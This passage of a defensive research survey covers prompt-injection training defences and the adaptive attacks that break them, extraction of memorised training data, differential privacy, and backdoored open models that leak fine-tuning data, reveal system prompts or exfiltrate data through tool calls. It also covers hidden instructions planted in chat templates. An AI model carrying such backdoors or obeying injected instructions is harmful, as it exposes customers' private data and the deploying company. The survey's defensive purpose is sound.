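where π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability under the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability under the frozen copy. So *d* is positive if training has made the reply more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The loss is

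−log σ(β[*d*(*y*<sub>w</sub>) − *d*(*y*<sub>l</sub>)])

where σ again squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how far the model should move from the original. At the start, both values of *d* are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training leaves the summary's probability alone but lowers the log-probability of "Lima" by 30, the expression in brackets is 30, σ(3) is about 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05. From then on the model has little left to gain from this example.

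In 2024, Chen and colleagues planted a harmless command in 208 tasks and measured how often their strongest attack, which had access to the model's weights, succeeded. It succeeded 89% of the time on the instruction-trained version of Mistral 7B and 97% on that of Llama 3 8B. StruQ reduced these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign reduced them to 1% and 8%. Simpler handwritten attacks never worked on the SecAlign models, which remained about as helpful as before on general questions.

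In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B and found that the model could then hardly use tools. SecAlign's training examples always put the planted command at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in an agent's input is often the user's request. Their revised method, also called Meta-SecAlign, puts about half of the commands at the beginning of the data. It also has the original model write the example replies, so that the training doesn't teach it another model's style.

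| Test of Llama 3.3 70B | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Success of fixed attacks in agent tasks | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Success of fixed attacks in text tasks | 95.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Success of a white-box GCG attack in text tasks | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's 0% in agent tasks is less impressive than it looks because the agent does almost nothing, which makes it hard to misuse. Of the models with reported results, only this Llama model improved, from 59.8% to 84.5%, while the others lost one or two points. The last row is the most worrying. The researchers write that prompt injection "is not solved".

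### Attackers who adapt

*May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, July 2025) tested StruQ and SecAlign with an attack designed for such defences. The attacker had the defended model's weights and knew its full input. Under the defences' own evaluation methods, but with a slightly longer attack text, the attack succeeded 75% of the time against a SecAlign version of Mistral and 57% against one of Llama 3. With still more text, the rate reached 80%. The single-digit rates from 2024 therefore reflected the limits of the attacks then available as much as the strength of the defence.

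Keeping a model's weights secret helps a company only if it has changed them itself, because anyone can download the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign models that Meta has published. Attackers also don't always need the weights, as participants in the public competition showed by breaking the 70-billion-parameter model in most of the competition's scenarios.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, argued that defences in general should be tested against attackers who can adapt to them. The later *SecPO* paper reports that the strongest attacks of this kind, including Nasr and colleagues', succeed against Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time. These attacks find effective wording by trial and error or train a second model to write it, and they don't need access to the target's weights. Nasr and colleagues' attack succeeded on 78.8% of agent tasks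 against a Meta-SecAlign version of Qwen3.6 27B when given 800 attempts per task.

SecPO tries to fix two faults in the earlier training. The first is that SecAlign's frozen copy of the original model reads the same attacked document as the model in training. Since the original model is easily fooled, SecAlign measures progress from a poor starting point. SecPO gives the frozen copy the clean document. In the example above, suppose the planted question had shifted the original model's preference towards "Lima" by 30 on the same logarithmic scale. SecPO would subtract that 30, leaving zero in the brackets and a loss of 0.69, so the model would still have plenty to learn from an example that SecAlign treated as nearly finished.

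The second fault is that SecAlign trains on weak attacks. SecPO adds adversarial training, in which another model tries up to 240 planted texts for each example and the defended model learns from the strongest. Together, the changes reduced the success rate of Nasr and colleagues' attack from 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign to 8.8%, with no noticeable loss on nine tests of usefulness. This shows that further training can make an open-weight model far more resistant to prompt injection than its base. But SecPO's own developers ran the tests, and SecAlign also looked very secure until other people attacked it.

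### Whether trained resistance survives

The insurer might download a model with one of these defences and fine-tune it on past claims. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that repeats the injection tests after such fine-tuning. Refusals are also a trained behaviour, and fine-tuning on only 1,600 harmless examples can weaken them, which suggests that the defence could weaken too. If the company's data contains no examples of either behaviour, the fine-tuning loss doesn't directly penalise losing it.

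The closest comparison comes from jailbreaks. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) reports tests of several defences before and after harmless fine-tuning. Preference training, the general method behind SecAlign, usually gave the lowest attack success rates both times, but the rates could still rise substantially after fine-tuning, especially for one well-known role-play attack. Some resistance may therefore survive fine-tuning, but not necessarily enough to protect the model.

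Chen and colleagues' defence, Meta-SecAlign, is a LoRA update whose strength can be adjusted without retraining. As they scaled the update down towards the undefended model, attacks succeeded more often. If later fine-tuning happened to cancel part of the update, the company might lose some of its protection in the same way. But fine-tuning on claims also moves the weights in other directions, so these results can't be used to predict how much protection the company would lose.

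The insurer could instead add the defence after training the model for its own task. In 2024 Chen and colleagues did something similar with three raw models, giving each ordinary instruction training before SecAlign, and the defence still worked well against the attacks they tried. Meta-SecAlign might suit this order better because it uses the model's own replies as examples, which should help preserve the insurer's style. But the insurer would have to check that the assistant could still handle claims, and repeat the defence training whenever it fine-tuned the model again.

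Quantizing or merging the finished model could also alter its behaviour. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that there is still no reliable way to certify that safety training has survived such changes, and recommends running the same set of security tests after every update. For the insurer, those tests should include planted commands as well as harmful requests, and use the exact input format of the finished application. Training a model to ignore commands in a marked data section may not help if the claims software pastes the repair shop's estimate into the user's message.

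## Experiments on extracting private training data

Fine-tuning on past claims can change both what the insurer's assistant reveals and which commands it follows. The assistant keeps whatever text its base model had memorised, and it may memorise some of the claims too. Further training can also make a model produce older text that it had stopped producing. A passage that a private model reproduces word for word could therefore come from the company's files or from the base model's training data. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) separated the two sources by first removing every passage that the base model could already complete, then counting what fine-tuning had added.

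### Measuring memorisation

Researchers can't read a memorised passage from the weights, so they usually infer memorisation from what a model produces. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) defines extractable memorisation as training data that an attacker can efficiently recover by querying a model, without knowing the data beforehand. Many tests give the attacker more help. Borkar and colleagues, for example, gave each model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and counted the passage as memorised if the next 50 tokens matched exactly. An attacker who knows how a company's letters usually begin has a similar advantage.

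Membership inference asks only whether a passage was in the training data. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, compared the probabilities that the base model and the fine-tuned model assign to a passage *x*:

LR(*x*) = *P*<sub>base</sub>(*x*) / *P*<sub>tuned</sub>(*x*)

A low ratio means fine-tuning made the passage much more probable, which suggests the passage was in the fine-tuning data. Researchers often measure how well such tests work by their AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random training passage above a random unseen one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

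Exposure measures how strongly a model favours a secret that the tester has planted in the training data. If *R* is the set of possible secrets and the model ranks them by probability, the exposure of secret *r* is

exposure(*r*) = log<sub>2</sub>|*R*| − log<sub>2</sub> rank(*r*)

Suppose the insurer adds an invented six-digit code to one of its training letters. After fine-tuning the model, the insurer has it score all million possible codes. If the planted code ranks first, its exposure is 19.9 bits. If it ranks thousandth, its exposure is 10.0 bits. A code halfway down the list, where an unseen code would rank on average, has an exposure of 1 bit.

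High scores on these measures don't guarantee that an attacker can extract anything. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data. They tested how well exposure predicted which ones they could extract, and found an AUC of 0.69. One membership test had scored above 0.96 at recognising training records in several models, but only 0.54 at predicting which secrets could be extracted. A company therefore has to try extracting data from its model to find out whether it leaks.

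### What the base model already contains

Chat training makes memorised text harder to extract but doesn't remove it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that ChatGPT avoided completing passages it had memorised, which made the training look effective. The researchers then found an attack that disrupted the model's conversational behaviour and, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, made ChatGPT emit training data 150 times as often as in normal use.

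Open-weight models can contain very long passages of their training text. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes earlier work in which Cooper and colleagues extracted a near-verbatim copy of an entire *Harry Potter* novel from Llama 3.1 70B. A developer's instruction data can also be extracted. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that prompts built from chat-formatting tokens made models produce exact or close copies of their instruction examples. The researchers could confirm this only for models whose developers had published the data.

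A private model may inherit all of this text, but that adds little risk if the base model is open-weight, because an attacker who wants its training data can download the original and query it without limit. The private model does add risk for the company's own files, which exist only in the fine-tuned weights.

### How repetition affects new text

In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (December 2025), Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine measured how often fine-tuned models revealed phone numbers. They used emails from the energy company Enron, a standard public dataset for such tests, and mixed 14,500 ordinary emails with 2,000 target emails that each contained a phone number. Half of the targets appeared once and the rest two to five times. After fine-tuning two small models with LoRA, they gave each model the text that came before a number and checked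 whether it continued with exactly the right digits.

| Model | One copy | Two copies | Three copies | Four copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The attacker can also use the models' confidence to tell correct numbers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.91.

However, the rates for a single copy may be too high. They include any numbers that the base models could already produce, and those models may have seen the Enron emails, which have long been public. If a sender's signature also appeared in the ordinary emails, a number counted as appearing once would really have appeared several times.

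Noor and colleagues' November 2026 audit had tighter controls. They divided their 800 secrets into groups that appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times among 75,000 ordinary examples, then fine-tuned four models with LoRA. Here too, the attacker knew the text before each secret. For Llama 3.2 1B, the extraction rate was 16.4% at five copies, 64.4% at ten and 94.7% at twenty. Gemma 2 2B leaked more at the same counts, 46.9% at five copies and 88.1% at ten. Gemma 3 1B's rate stayed near zero up to ten copies but reached 61.7% at fifty.

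The groups contained different secrets, so Noor and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 2B on the same 50 secrets at several levels of repetition. The average extraction rate rose from zero at one copy to 36% at five and 90% at ten, which shows that repetition itself caused the increase.

For the same Llama model with five copies, the two studies found rates of 73.6% and 16.4%. They used different data and probably trained with different intensity, so the insurer can't use either figure to set a safe number of copies. Customers' phone numbers are likely to appear repeatedly in its files anyway, because a single claim can produce a dozen letters.

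Longer passages are harder to extract exactly. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B, making one pass over a million passages from each of six sources. The share it memorised because of fine-tuning ranged from 0.015% for general web text to 4.09% for chatbot conversations and 4.59% for Enron emails. Emails and conversations are most like the data companies hold, but they contain many templates, so some of the memorised text may be harmless boilerplate.

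Borkar and colleagues also found that larger models memorised more. For Qwen2.5 models with *N* parameters, memorisation grew in proportion to *N*<sup>0.39</sup> to *N*<sup>0.83</sup>, so a model ten times as large would memorise between 2.5 and 6.8 times as many passages. The phone number experiments used models with at most two billion parameters, so an insurer that fine-tunes an eight-billion-parameter model might see higher rates.

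### Whether LoRA prevents memorisation

Both phone number experiments used LoRA, yet Wang and Li (2025) concluded in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* that LoRA is highly resistant to extraction. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers, with up to 20 copies of each passage. They generated 1,000 texts from each model, with no prompt except the token that marks the start of a text, and used a plagiarism detector to compare the texts with the training data. The detector flagged more than half of the texts as paraphrases with full fine-tuning and 20 copies, but almost none with LoRA.

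Savine found that memorisation grew with LoRA's rank, the width of the added matrices. After Llama 2 7B had trained on about 3,000 short medical reports, membership inference became more accurate as the rank rose to about 50, then levelled off. Even at rank 1, the model could complete, word for word, a sentence planted 16 times in the training data when it almost always chose the most probable token. When it chose tokens more randomly, only about a fifth of the completion matched.

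| Study | What the attacker starts with | What counts as success | Result with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Li | A start token | A text that resembles a training passage | Almost none, even with 20 copies |
| Savine | A complete passage | Recognising it as training data | Accuracy rises with rank, then levels off |
| Al Sahili and colleagues | The text before a phone number | The exact digits | 33.5–44.8% with one copy |
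| Noor and colleagues | The text before a secret | The secret appears in the reply | 64.4% for Llama 3.2 1B with ten copies |

Repetition can't explain the disagreement. Wang and Li made ten passes through their data, so a passage with 20 copies went through the model 200 times. Noor and colleagues made three passes, so a secret with ten copies went through only 30 times.

The definitions explain much more. A sample of a thousand unprompted texts shows how often a model repeats its training data without being led to it, but could easily miss any particular letter. An attacker who already has the start of that letter can target it directly. Wang and Li's measures also compare whole passages, so a text with a correct phone number but otherwise new wording would probably not count as a repetition. The type of data may also matter, since a phone number is much shorter than a passage from a scientific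 paper.

The disagreement over rank is smaller than it seems. Wang and Li also report slightly more similarity to the training data at higher ranks, although their figures don't rise consistently.

Wang and Li's comparison still suggests that LoRA memorises less than full fine-tuning. But they used the same learning rate for both, and full fine-tuning usually needs a lower one, so part of the gap may come from using too high a rate for full fine-tuning. They acknowledge that stronger attacks might extract more. The insurer shouldn't rely on LoRA to protect short secrets whose surrounding text an attacker can guess.

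### Bringing back older text

A model can also retain private text from an earlier round of fine-tuning. In *Sleeping Secrets* (October 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues tested whether an attacker could recover this text without any of the original records. They trained six models on the names and email addresses of Enron correspondents, then on Wikipedia text, after which the models produced fewer correct addresses. The attacker, who had the weights of the resulting model, used it to generate guesses for a list of names, then fine-tuned it on the 50 guesses to which the model assigned the highest probability.

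The attack recovered between 6 and 21 more of the 100 target addresses than direct questions did. The gain was largest for GPT-2 Medium, from 42 addresses to 63. The attack still recovered 57 from that model when the attacker used only names that were not in the earlier training.

To check whether fine-tuning had simply taught the model what Enron addresses look like, Li and colleagues applied the same LoRA updates to a matching model that had never seen the target addresses. It got 13 right before the updates and 13 after. Those were presumably guessable from people's names, but the other model's improvement depended on having seen the addresses before.

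The method worked much less well when the researchers paired names with random strings. It also made almost no difference after unlearning, which trains a model to suppress chosen answers. In one setting, the recovery rate rose only from 71.0% to 71.3%. An insurer's policy numbers are more like random strings than email addresses, so they may be harder to recover. Still, an insurer that builds each year's assistant from the previous year's shouldn't assume that training on newer claims has erased the older ones.

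Fine-tuning can also recover data from a base model's original training. Cooper recounts that Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service to weaken the training that keeps it behaving like a chatbot. The altered model then reproduced pieces of *New York Times* articles. Rando and his colleagues counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter ones can easily be coincidences. The attack required only a customer account that allowed fine-tuning, not access to the model's weights.

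In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries from 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, including single passages of more than 460 words. Models fine-tuned on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text from other writers' books, as did models fine-tuned on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels. Fine-tuning on synthetic stories led to much less reproduction.

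In September 2026 Cooper argued that the headline percentages are invalid. Liu and colleagues counted any match of five or more words, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt. Their summaries also included names, events and some of the original phrases, in order. A good writing model could therefore match short stretches of a book it had never seen. After training on synthetic stories, GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, which Liu and colleagues treated as minimal. Cooper wanted the whole procedure run on books published after the models' training, as a negative control.

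Cooper also complained that the paper did not break the matches down by length, but at least one version does. For models trained only on Murakami, 76.6% of the matched words were in stretches of five to nine words, and 5.6% were in stretches of 50 or more. Average coverage was 48.5%, so about 2.7% of a typical book was in long matches. Among the exceptions, GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in stretches of at least 50 words. Liu and colleagues also estimated chance matches by comparing books with text generated for unrelated books, but this doesn't replace the control Cooper wanted, because the summaries could still have supplied part of the answer.

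Cooper accepts that the long matches are real and that fine-tuning can reveal memorised text, but disputes how much it reveals. Companies therefore can't assume that a base model's memorised text will stay hidden if they fine-tune on harmless data, but the percentages from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* are a poor guide to how much their own models would reproduce.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence a trained model. A training procedure *M* is differentially private if, for any two datasets *D*<sub>1</sub> and *D*<sub>2</sub> that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes *S*,

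Pr[*M*(*D*<sub>1</sub>) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> Pr[*M*(*D*<sub>2</sub>) ∈ *S*] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose one letter contains a random six-digit code, and *S* covers every outcome in which an attacker's first guess at the code is right. Without that letter in the data, the attacker has a one-in-a-million chance. With ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001, including the letter can raise the chance to at most 0.00016, or about one in 6,300. This limit holds for any attack, including those not yet invented.

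The guarantee weakens quickly if the code appears in several letters. With two letters, the datasets with and without the code differ in two records, so the inequality applies twice and the limit rises to 2.4%. With three, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer rules anything out. The insurer could treat all of a customer's letters as one record, but it would then need to add more noise for the same guarantee. The customer's number might also appear in another driver's claim, which this grouping would not cover.

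The usual method, DP-SGD, changes how the model learns from each batch of examples. It calculates a gradient *g* for each example separately and shrinks any that are longer than a limit *C*:

*g*′ = *g* · min(1, *C*/‖*g*‖)

It then adds random noise to the sum of these gradients before updating the weights. Clipping limits each example's influence, and the noise hides much of the influence that remains.

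Noor and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with DP-SGD at ε = 5. The table's second column shows the share of secrets they extracted across all levels of repetition. The other columns show the models' accuracy on two ordinary tasks, first with ordinary fine-tuning and then with DP-SGD.

| Model | Secrets extracted | Sorting news by topic | Judging whether one sentence follows from another |
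|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.6% → 0% | 89.9% → 77.8% | 78.8% → 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.7% → 0% | 90.1% → 83.3% | 86.5% → 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.3% → 0% | 89.6% → 74.7% | 74.6% → 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 5.4% → 0% | 88.7% → 47.8% | 54.1% → 32.4% |

DP-SGD prevented every attempted extraction, even of secrets with 50 copies, for which the formal guarantee is practically meaningless. Ten random attempts per secret also recovered nothing, though a stronger attack might succeed. Clipping without noise was unreliable. At 50 copies, it left Llama's extraction rate at 100% and raised Gemma 3's from 61.7% to 83.3%.

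DP-SGD caused a large drop in accuracy, though the largest model, Gemma 2 2B, lost the least. Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes for both methods to make the comparison fair, but DP-SGD often works better with its own settings, so careful tuning might reduce the drop.

Google released VaultGemma in 2025 after pretraining it from scratch with differential privacy, which protects individual sequences in the pretraining data but not data that a company adds later. After fine-tuning it without differential privacy, Noor and colleagues extracted 45.8% of the secrets that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data. VaultGemma leaked less than the other models, but it also performed worst at judging sentences, so it may have learned less from the same training. When fine-tuning also used DP-SGD, it did no better on that task than guessing among the three possible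 answers.

### Keeping secrets out of the weights

Removing duplicates is cheaper and shouldn't hurt accuracy much. It reduces the repetition that drives memorisation, but a standard filter only detects whole passages that are nearly identical. If a customer's phone number appears in ten different letters, the filter may keep all ten. Al Sahili and colleagues' results also suggest that a model can memorise text that appears only once.

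Removing the secrets themselves is more effective when a company can find them. Software can replace phone numbers and policy numbers with placeholders, though it is more likely to miss an unusual diagnosis or a description that identifies someone without naming them. Borkar and colleagues looked for risky text another way, by training a classifier to predict which passages a model would memorise. It used measurements from the base model and the results of one earlier fine-tuning run. For Pythia 1.4B, the top 1% of the classifier's ranking contained 94.6% of the web passages that the model later memorised, but only 7.2% of the memorised conversations. Removing the highest-ranked passages substantially reduced memorisation with almost no loss of usefulness. However, the method is least reliable on conversations, which are probably closest to the insurer's letters.

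These precautions may not work if the base model is malicious. An attacker can publish a model built to make fine-tuning data easier to steal. Keeping a secret out of the training data protects it from this attack too.

The insurer could therefore remove the personal details from the letters before training and keep them only in its claims database. The assistant would still learn the style and procedure. When a handler opens a claim, ordinary software would check the handler's permissions and fetch only that file. Retrieved documents can still leak, for instance if a planted command makes the assistant send them to someone. But the insurer can correct a permission or delete a file immediately, whereas removing a memorised phone number would mean retraining the model and replacing every copy.

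## Experiments with tampered public models

The base model's weaknesses described so far have been accidental, but anyone who publishes a model, or republishes a smaller or modified copy of one, can also plant a weakness on purpose. The usual method is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so a company could test it, fine-tune it on private records and deploy it without noticing the backdoor.

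### Recovering a company's training data

*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the publisher of an open-source model could plant a backdoor that later reveals a company's fine-tuning data. The publisher trains the model on ordinary conversations mixed with special examples. Each special prompt contains a secret instruction and an opening word, and the correct reply is a user query beginning with that word, taken from the ordinary conversations. A smaller set of examples teaches the model to say that it has seen no such query when none exists.

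The publisher doesn't need to know anything about the company's data. The model learns to connect the secret instruction with whatever users wrote in its training data. When the company fine-tunes the model on its own records, that connection remains, and the same instruction makes the model output the queries in those records.

Zhang and colleagues planted the backdoor in two Qwen and two Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Acting as the company, they fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples from Dolly or from a collection of finance questions. They then acted as an attacker who could only send prompts and read replies. They tried 50 to 300 common opening words and sampled 2,000 replies for each word that seemed to occur in the data. This recovered up to 76.3% of the queries word for word. When the attacker knew every real opening word and how many queries began with it, the share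 reached 94.9% for the largest model.

Ordinary memorisation accounts for some of the recovered queries. In one comparison, using Qwen2.5 7B and Dolly, the secret instruction recovered 39.6% of the queries from the tampered model and 9.1% from a similar model without the backdoor. The tampering did not noticeably lower scores on two tests of general ability, so those tests wouldn't reveal it.

The realistic setting somewhat favored the attacker. The list of common opening words came from three public datasets, including Dolly itself. Sampling 2,000 replies for each of 50 words also takes 100,000 prompts, which a company might notice. The attacker needs access to the model too, so if the insurer's public chatbot and internal assistant had learned from the same claims, the chatbot would be much more exposed.

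### Loss on the customer's words

The attack depends on a detail of fine-tuning. The loss given earlier for the insurer covers only the replies. Some training programs also compute it on the user's query *x*:

*L* = −Σ<sub>j</sub> log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*<sub>j</sub> | *x*<sub>1:j−1</sub>) − Σ<sub>k</sub> log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>k</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1:k−1</sub>)

The first sum rewards the model for predicting what the customer wrote, so the model memorises some of it. Chat models normally write only the assistant's side of a conversation, so most of this text does not appear in their output, but the backdoor gives the attacker a way to extract it.

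To measure the effect of removing the first sum, Zhang and colleagues compared each extracted text *r* with the training query *x* that shared the longest identical opening *p*. Counting lengths in tokens, the match is

2|*p*| / (|*x*| + |*r*|)

If a 10-token reply shares its first 6 tokens with a 14-token query, the match is 12/24, or 50%. The table shows the average match for models fine-tuned on Dolly.

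| How the company trained or stored the model | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor, full fine-tuning | 13.4% | 14.4% |
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning | 29.8% | 43.3% |
| Backdoor, LoRA | 30.6% | 40.0% |
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning, then 8-bit quantization | 30.2% | 46.3% |
| Backdoor, 1,000 jailbreak prompts with refusals added | 33.9% | 39.8% |
| Backdoor, loss on answers only | 5.2% | Not tested |

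Computing the loss only on answers was the only easy change that worked. Whether a company does this may depend on how it formats its data. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for version 1.12.0 of a popular fine-tuning library, describes two defaults. If each record is a conversation, the loss also covers the user's messages unless the company changes a setting. If each record consists of a prompt and a completion, the loss covers only the completion. The insurer could easily choose the conversation format without realising that the choice affects privacy.

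Excluding queries from the training loss doesn't protect the replies. A good reply to a claimant often repeats a name, an address or a policy number, and the model still trains on those details. Zhang and colleagues tried to recover only queries, so they didn't test whether replies could be recovered.

### Other defences and a less alarming rerun

A company might look for the backdoor by asking the model, in the company's own words, to repeat its training queries. This worked when the secret instruction was an ordinary English request. A paraphrase of it recovered 26.7% of the queries, compared with 4.6% from an untampered model. But when Zhang and colleagues used a nonsense phrase as the trigger, the ordinary request recovered only 6.2%, while the trigger itself recovered 35.9%.

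Training for longer made the leak worse because the model memorised more. Differential privacy almost eliminated the leak but reduced accuracy on a mathematics test from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%.

The only independent rerun found much less leakage. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tried the backdoor on four models and three datasets, and recovered between 0.2% and 5.7% of the queries almost word for word. They recovered more from the tampered models than from untampered ones in six of the 12 comparisons, and less in the other six.

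Their attacker had a harder task. It sampled about 100 replies per opening word or topic instead of 2,000, and the company made three passes through its data instead of five. The mathematics and programming questions were also longer, averaging 64 and 170 tokens, compared with 12 for the finance questions. But results were also low on the third dataset, the same finance collection that Zhang and colleagues had used. Furukawa and Oprea ran the backdoor as a baseline for their own attack, so they had less reason than its inventors to maximise its results. The 76.3% is probably what a patient attacker can achieve in favourable conditions, rather than a typical loss.

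One attack doesn't need a tampered model. A malicious user adds examples to the company's fine-tuning data, each consisting of a request for a question on some topic and a question that fits the request. With 50 of these among about 5,000 legitimate examples, the share of other people's questions that the attacker could recover from Qwen2.5 14B rose from 2.4% to 8.8%. When the attacker could only chat with a hosted model whose logs the company later used for training, 100 such examples raised the share to 3.5%. Computing the loss only on answers removed most of the leakage in mathematics and programming tests. An insurer that trains a model on its public chatbot's logs lets strangers write part of the training data, even if the model it downloaded hadn't been tampered with.

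### Traps in the weights

An earlier attack stores training records in the weights directly. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, built it from single units that compute

*h* = max(0, *w* · *x* + *b*)

The attacker chooses *w* and *b* so that very few inputs make *h* positive. Suppose only one record, *x̂*, makes *h* positive. If *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to *h*, a training step of size η lowers the weights by η*gx̂* and the bias by η*g*. Anyone who knows the original values can divide the first change by the second to get *x̂*. For example, if *x̂* is (0.2, 0.6) and η*g* is 10, the weights fall by 2 and 6 and the bias falls by 10. Dividing 2 and 6 by 10 gives 0.2 and 0.6.

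The same step can also switch the unit off. If η*g* is large and positive and the inputs contain no negative numbers, *h* stays at zero for every later input, so later training doesn't overwrite the record. Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of training examples this way from image classifiers and from BERT, a small language model they fine-tuned to sort questions by type. Some of the recovered sentences were almost perfect.

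The attack is unlikely to threaten the insurer's assistant, because the attacker needs the fine-tuned weights, which the insurer doesn't publish. Feng and Tramèr did recover a training image from a small network by querying it, but each query was an arbitrary list of numbers, which nobody can send to a chatbot that accepts only text. They tested fully fine-tuned classifiers and left LoRA for later work. They also reported only the runs in which the traps didn't ruin the model. Their most general finding is that differentially private training can leak nearly as much as its guarantee permits when the base model is malicious. A loose guarantee that looks adequate in tests on untampered models may therefore be unsafe.

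In another paper titled *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) tested a more modest attack that needs only queries. They altered public models, including large language models, in a way that made membership inference much more accurate after the models were fine-tuned.

### Whether planted behaviour survives

As with planted commands, fine-tuning doesn't directly penalise a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the company's records, so the backdoor may survive. Zhang and colleagues showed this with a second backdoor, which lets the attacker recognise models derived from the tampered one. They trained two models to answer one meaningless string with another. After fine-tuning on Dolly, the models still did so 99% and 81% of the time.

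Other backdoors survive fine-tuning less well. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes one that makes a model reveal its system prompt when the input reaches a certain length, regardless of its wording. The researchers planted it with programming data and then fine-tuned the model to sort news by topic, after which the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. Accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so the company would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor from the model's accuracy.

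Compression can activate a backdoor. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that aims to stay dormant until someone merges the model with another. The researchers also tested other changes on a tampered Llama 3.1 8B. Before these changes, the model complied with no harmful requests, with or without the trigger. One light pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples left the backdoor dormant, with a success rate of 0.83%. After 8-bit quantization, the rate was 91.67% with the trigger and 72.5% without it. Most of that increase reflects general damage to the model's refusals, since the trigger added only 19 points. But a company that tested the full-precision model and deployed the quantized one would have missed the problem either way.

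If an assistant has tools, the hidden behaviour could be leaking data. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes training a model to send data out through a tool call that looks like ordinary retrieval. The triggers are common terms from the target's field, so the company's own staff would set them off. At the insurer, a handler might trigger the leak by asking about a cracked windscreen. The researchers suggest that attackers could distribute such models as 4-bit copies, which many companies download from strangers.

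Checking a downloaded model for backdoors is difficult without knowing the trigger. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, repeatedly fed a model's output back to it as the next prompt, so that the text drifted towards whatever the model had last trained on. They tested six models in which they had planted backdoors. A single starting prompt exposed the malicious behaviour 19.2% of the time, and using several made detection much more likely. The check requires a way to recognise malicious output, which is harder when the output is a plausible tool call.

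### Model files and chat templates

Some downloaded models come with their own program code, which runs on the company's machines. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes code that finds passwords and similar secrets in the data during fine-tuning and makes the model memorise them. The attacker later recovers them by querying the finished model. Disconnecting the training machine from the internet doesn't prevent this, because the secrets are stored in the model's weights.

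Nearly all chat models also come with a chat template, a short program that runs each time someone sends a message, inserting the role tags and joining the conversation into one text. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) shows that an attacker can edit the template to add hidden instructions when a trigger phrase appears. The weights stay unchanged, and the altered files passed every automated security scan on the largest model-sharing site. The added text also bypasses filters that check users' messages. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that puts the instructions in the system prompt, which chat models are trained to give the highest priority.

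This is effectively prompt injection by the model's distributor. Fine-tuning changes the weights but not the template, so the hidden instructions remain unless the company replaces the file. Nobody can read a backdoor in eight billion weights, but a template is short and readable, so the insurer can compare it with the original developer's version in a few minutes.

### Tampering found in public downloads

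In November 2026, this kind of tampering was found outside the laboratory. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. All five used GGUF, a common file format for running models locally. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports 226,310 GGUF repositories, so about one in 45,000 of them was malicious.

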